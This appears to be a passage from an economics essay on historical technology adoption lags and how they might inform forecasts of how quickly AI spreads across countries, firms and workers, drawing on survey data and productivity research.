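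| Wind power | 1978, large turbine in Denmark | Electricity generated | 23 | 32 of 53 |
| 2G | 1991, launch in Finland | People covered by a network | 8 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G | 2001, public launch in Japan | People covered by a network | 7 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | People covered by a network | 2 | 32 of 54 |

Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the trend toward shorter lags, but much of the difference comes from the event used as the starting point. The lag for a mobile network starts when a company begins to sell the service. For solar power it starts with a laboratory device, and for electric cars with a prototype, so the lag includes the decades in which engineers made the technology good and cheap enough to sell widely. Almost all of the electric car lags fall between 33 and 40 years, with a standard deviation of one year. The 37-year lag for electric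 cars therefore mostly measures how long every country waited for a practical electric car, and is a poor measure of how fast it then spread from one country to another.

The lags for mobile networks have the opposite problem. The series count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, even people without a phone that can use it, so they measure how fast operators built networks, not how fast people started using them. The 4G data also begin in 2012, only three years after the launch in Norway, which leaves little room for a lag longer than three or four years.

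The same issue affects Fink and colleagues' findings on intensity of use. They estimate that intensity in developing countries averages 110 percent of the level in advanced economies for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G, and they interpret this as a sign that digital technologies are narrowing the old gap. But their estimates for cell phones and the internet, which CHAT measures by counting users, are only 43 and 44 percent. So the evidence of convergence concerns coverage, and it doesn't show that people in poor countries use digital technologies as much as people in rich ones.

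Fink and colleagues report in their abstract that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match their table, where the only technologies from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. The average for everything invented since 1950 is about 17 years, so the abstract may give the wrong date. They also found that lags shortened by 5.7 percent with each later year of invention after 1990, compared with 0.9 percent before. The faster rate comes entirely from comparing three mobile networks, so it is poor evidence that technologies in general have begun to spread faster.

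## How to use the estimates as a prior for the spread of AI

A prior is what a forecaster expects from past cases before considering the evidence on the new one. The crudest prior for AI adds the 45-year average adoption lag to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gives 2067 as the year the average country will adopt AI. Using other invention dates and trends with the same body of research gives dates as early as 1973.

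Few forecasts of AI seem to use Comin and Hobijn's estimates. In *How will AI affect the economy?*, an undated essay apparently from late 2023, Comin cites the trend toward shorter lags and predicts that AI applications will spread faster than any earlier technology. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) uses Comin and Mestieri's later estimates to set how far poor countries will trail rich ones. Most other forecasters choose a few technologies themselves to compare with AI, such as personal computers or American household goods.

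### What to forecast, and for which country

A forecast could be about when a country first uses AI, what share of its people or firms use it, how much they use it, or how it affects productivity. Adoption lags are evidence about when use begins, and the later outcomes can take much longer. Comin expects AI to spread quickly but raise productivity slowly, because it is a general-purpose technology, which many industries can use but which needs many complementary inventions. Demand for electricity stayed low until people could buy radios, washing machines and refrigerators, about four decades after Edison's light bulb. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, long after computers had become common in offices.

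The adoption lags don't support Comin's claim that general-purpose technologies diffuse later than others. The average lag was 57 years for electricity and 54 for the telephone, which is about as old. It was 14 years for personal computers and 15 for cell phones, both of which date from 1973. If general-purpose technologies are slow, the delay seems to come after adoption.

The choice of country matters about as much. American lags average 21 years, so a forecast for the United States that uses 45 is more than twice too long before any allowance for how new AI is. For poor countries, Latham-Proença assumes a lag of 10 years behind the frontier, with a range of 5 to 20. In that model, a firm automates a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a worker, and

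D = h × log₂(R)

Here h is the number of years in which machine costs halve, and R is the ratio of machine costs to labor costs in the poor country divided by the same ratio in the rich country. If costs halve every three years and R is 10, the lag is 10 years. This D isn't interchangeable with Comin and Hobijn's, because it starts when rich countries automate the task and theirs starts when the technology is invented. Cheap labor also delays adoption in this model, whereas in theirs a country's income has no effect on the adoption date.

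Latham-Proença bases the 10-year figure on gaps of 6 to 8 years for recent technologies, plus an allowance for less intensive use. In Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, the gap between Western and other countries is only about 3 years for a technology invented in 1983, so the lower half of the range deserves more weight if the question is only when use begins.

### When AI was invented

Forecasters could date AI from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched it as a research field, from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer (the design behind today's language models), or from 2022. Adding the 45-year average lag to these years gives adoption dates of 2001, 2062 and 2067.

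The 2022 date is like the one Fink and colleagues used for mobile networks, the launch of a service, while the 2017 date is more like the one they used for solar power, a laboratory result. None of the dates Comin and Hobijn used for their 15 technologies resembles the 1956 date. In *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis with data to mid-2025, Epoch AI also considers 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and rejects earlier starting points because language models were much less useful then.

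Using the same kind of date on both sides of a comparison matters more. About 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group. That was 3 years after the IBM PC and 11 years after the first microprocessor machine. In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used AI in their jobs, 3 years after ChatGPT and 9 years after the transformer. AI spread faster whether one counts from the mass-market product or from the earlier breakthrough. But counting computers from 1973 and AI from 2022 greatly exaggerates the difference.

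### Which technologies to compare it with

The average adoption lag depends on the reference class, which is the set of past technologies that a forecaster treats as comparable to AI. The average is 45 years for all 15 technologies, about 12 years for the five invented since 1950, and 26 years for electricity, personal computers and the internet.

None of the 15 was a program that people could open on a device they already owned. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) argues that technologies spread quickly when they can use existing infrastructure, as language models use the internet, and slowly when they need new networks, as electric cars need charging stations. So even the 12-year average is probably too long for chatbots. It may be too short for AI in physical work, so a single prior for AI would average two very different cases. An American factory installed the first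 industrial robot in 1961, but Goldschlag notes that only 12 percent of US manufacturing establishments used robots by 2021.

Epoch AI used another reference class, American household technologies such as electricity and microwave ovens. Extrapolating their trends to 2022 gave 8 years to reach 10 percent of households and about 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. ChatGPT reached 10 percent of Americans as weekly users in just under 2 years, and 30 percent about six months later. The comparison is loose, since ChatGPT's users are individuals visiting a mostly free website, while the older figures count households that bought an appliance. But the gap is too large to be explained by counting individuals instead of households, and it is consistent with the argument about infrastructure.

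### How to extend the trend

The trend in Comin and Hobijn's estimates can't be extended in a straight line to AI, because it gives a negative adoption lag. Their estimated lag shrinks by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. Extending that trend from the internet (invented in 1983, with a lag of 8 years) to ChatGPT (released in 2022) gives 8 − 0.43 × 39, or about −9 years, which would put ChatGPT's adoption in 2013.

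Fink and colleagues' equation for all countries has a constant percentage decline instead:

ln D = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (invention year − 1820)

For an invention date of 2022, ln D is 2.11, so D is about 8 years. The table gives the results for each possible invention date, using this equation and Comin and Hobijn's separate equations for subsets of the data.

| Trend | AI from 1956 | AI from 2017 | AI from 2022 |
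|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the internet's lag | 20 years | −7 years | −9 years |
| Percentage decline, all countries and technologies | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| Percentage decline, rich countries | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage decline, developing countries | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Percentage decline, inventions before 1990 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Percentage decline, inventions after 1990 | – | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The 1956 column puts the typical country's adoption of AI in the 1970s, which is reason enough to reject 1956 as the starting date. The 1.6-year estimate in the last row looks closest to recent experience, but it is based only on the coverage of 2G, 3G and 4G networks.

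The rows for rich and developing countries also give reason to doubt the 8-year figure. Lags shortened faster in developing countries, so the two lines cross for technologies invented around 1980, and for later technologies the equations predict that rich countries adopt after poor ones. Nothing in the history of these technologies suggests that this happens. The lines cross because the equations assume each group's rate of decline stays constant forever. The equation for all countries makes the same assumption, though its answer looks more reasonable.

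Extrapolations of how intensively countries use a technology are less reliable. Fink and colleagues also fitted trends to developing countries' intensity of use relative to that of rich countries. For a technology invented in 2022, the trend for technologies from before 1990 gives 29 percent of the rich-country level, the trend for all technologies gives 51 percent, and the trend for those from after 1990 gives 151 percent. We therefore can't tell from these trends even whether developing countries will use AI less than rich ones.

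### AI has already arrived

The prior is no longer needed to forecast when countries first use AI, because WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release. WIPO contrasts this with about four decades for the telegraph and the car, but those figures are adoption lags, not the time until someone in each country first used the technology.

The records of ChatGPT use are still too short to estimate a comparable lag. When someone does estimate one, the date a country's data begin will cap the result, as it did for the internet. A country with usage figures from 2023 would get a lag of about a year at most, however slowly use grew afterwards.

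Surveys now also measure AI use by workers and firms. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries, and the St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) summarizes the results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI recently. The consultancy Kent Applied gives the bureau's latest figure for all businesses in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and Willison (2026) calculated averages by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

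| Outcome | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | US workers who use AI for their job, early 2026 | 43% | Bick and colleagues |
| Share of users | Workers in six European countries, early 2026 | 32% | Bick and colleagues |
| Share of users | US businesses, September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| Share of users | US businesses with 250 or more employees, to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
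| Share of users | Firms in the four-country executive survey | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Intensity | US work hours spent using AI, early 2026 | 5.2% | St. Louis Fed |
| Intensity | Average use by executives | 1.5 hours a week | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Productivity | Work time saved, averaged over all US workers | 2.3% | Bick and colleagues |
| Productivity | Executives who saw no effect at their firm in three years | About 90% | Yotzov and colleagues |

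The shares of firms differ so much partly because the surveys cover different firms and ask different questions. Wording alone can change the result a lot. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI in "producing goods or services", and 10 percent said yes. Goldschlag points out that when it asked about any business function that November, the figure was 17.3 percent. Joining the two series would show a surge that didn't happen. In October 2026 the Bureau changed "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in the question, which may disrupt the series again.

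Between those two changes, use rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in under eleven months, or about 4 percentage points every six months. Businesses had told the Bureau to expect almost exactly that increase. At the same pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2029. Diffusion often speeds up in the middle, so they may get there sooner, but this estimate is a better starting point than any of the extrapolated lags.

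AI most resembles the older technologies in how intensively people use it. If 43 percent of American workers use AI and they spend 5.2 percent of all work hours using it, the average user spends about an eighth of the working week with AI. In Germany, France and Italy, the share of work hours spent using AI is less than a third of the American share, a much wider gap than in the share of workers who use it.

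The gaps between rich and poor countries are wider still. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was about 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Anthropic (2026) found no sign of these gaps closing between August and November 2025, and in its March 2026 update the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use had risen from 45 to 48 percent. These figures cover one company's product and, unlike Comin and Mestieri's intensities, aren't adjusted for income. Still, Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern of early arrival followed by persistently unequal use for the twentieth century.

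### Will the economic effects take decades?

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes the steps they describe: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and organizations, laws and norms change to make use of them. Fast progress in the lab shortens only the early steps. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* allows that some sectors will change quickly, but predicts that the broader economy will change only after many sectors have adopted AI.

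Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why the wait would show up in productivity statistics. Firms have to spend on training, software and new procedures before a general-purpose technology pays off, and national accounts miss much of this investment. Measured productivity therefore looks weak at first and rises later, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Goldman Sachs applied a J-curve to AI, modeled on the personal computer. Fortune (2026) reports that this analysis puts the payoff around 2030 at the earliest and the peak around 2034, and that reorganization was the main bottleneck for the PC.

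The 2030 date matches the 8-year adoption lag counted from 2022, but the two figures measure different things, so the match isn't evidence for either. The analogy also depends on when the computer's benefits arrived. If they arrived in the mid-1990s, as Comin says, they took about 14 years from the IBM PC and 22 from the first microprocessor machine. The same intervals for AI would end in 2036, counted from ChatGPT, and 2039, counted from the transformer.

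A good deal of current evidence supports this view. Most executives have seen no effect so far, although those in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. In Bick and colleagues' data, differences in the mix of workers and firms statistically account for 55 percent of the gap between the United States and Europe. Adding whether firms encourage workers to use AI accounts for nearly all of the gap.

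They also found that productivity has grown faster since 2022 in industries that use AI more, but they don't claim that AI caused this. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) found that skills and earlier digital investment partly explain why firms that use AI are more productive.

Appel and colleagues instead emphasize the speed of AI's spread. People can use AI on equipment they already have, by typing or speaking, without special training. Anthropic's January 2026 study estimated that AI use per person could even out across American states in 2 to 5 years, compared with about 50 years for important twentieth-century technologies. That estimate is based on changes over three months.

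New versions also spread fast. In Comin and Hobijn's model, the adoption lag is also the age of the best vintage in use. Epoch AI found that paying developers on one platform moved nearly all their use of Anthropic's models to the newest one within two months. Most people were further behind. In April 2025, about 95 percent of ChatGPT users were on the free tier, which mostly offered weaker models.

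This is all consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor, because it concerns access and use rather than reorganization. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will need to do costly work on their data before AI has the context to do complex jobs.

AI might also do some of the reorganizing itself, which challenges the historical pattern more directly. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI could work out how to apply a new technology in unfamiliar settings, a job skilled workers used to do. In Comin and Hobijn's formula, this would shorten the lag by lowering b, the barriers to adoption. Faster improvement between vintages would also shorten the lag. The same is true in Latham-Proença's formula, where the 10-year lag would fall to a little over 3 years if machine costs halved every year instead of every three years. No earlier technology in CHAT could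 help its buyers work out how to use it, so the historical lags can't be used to estimate how much difference that help would make.

Anthropic is an early and very favorable test, since it makes the technology and employs many people who know how to use it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that output per person had risen. They also found that reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week, so staff began building tools to monitor the agents. Capable AI seems to have lowered some of the costs of adoption at Anthropic while making human attention scarcer.

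How much income a country loses by adopting AI late depends mostly on how much AI can do. Comin and Hobijn's rule that each year of lag lowers income by about 2 percent applies to a country that adopts every technology late, at postwar rates of progress. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, AI raises annual growth at the frontier from 2 percent to 18 percent, and a ten-year delay then leaves a country with about a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had.

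Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, treat the number of tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, and the gain per task as separate inputs. The historical spread of technologies could inform their assumption about how widely people use AI, but not the other two. In their scenarios, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. They note that the muted effects on the labor market so far are consistent both with effects staying small and with the start of a much larger change.
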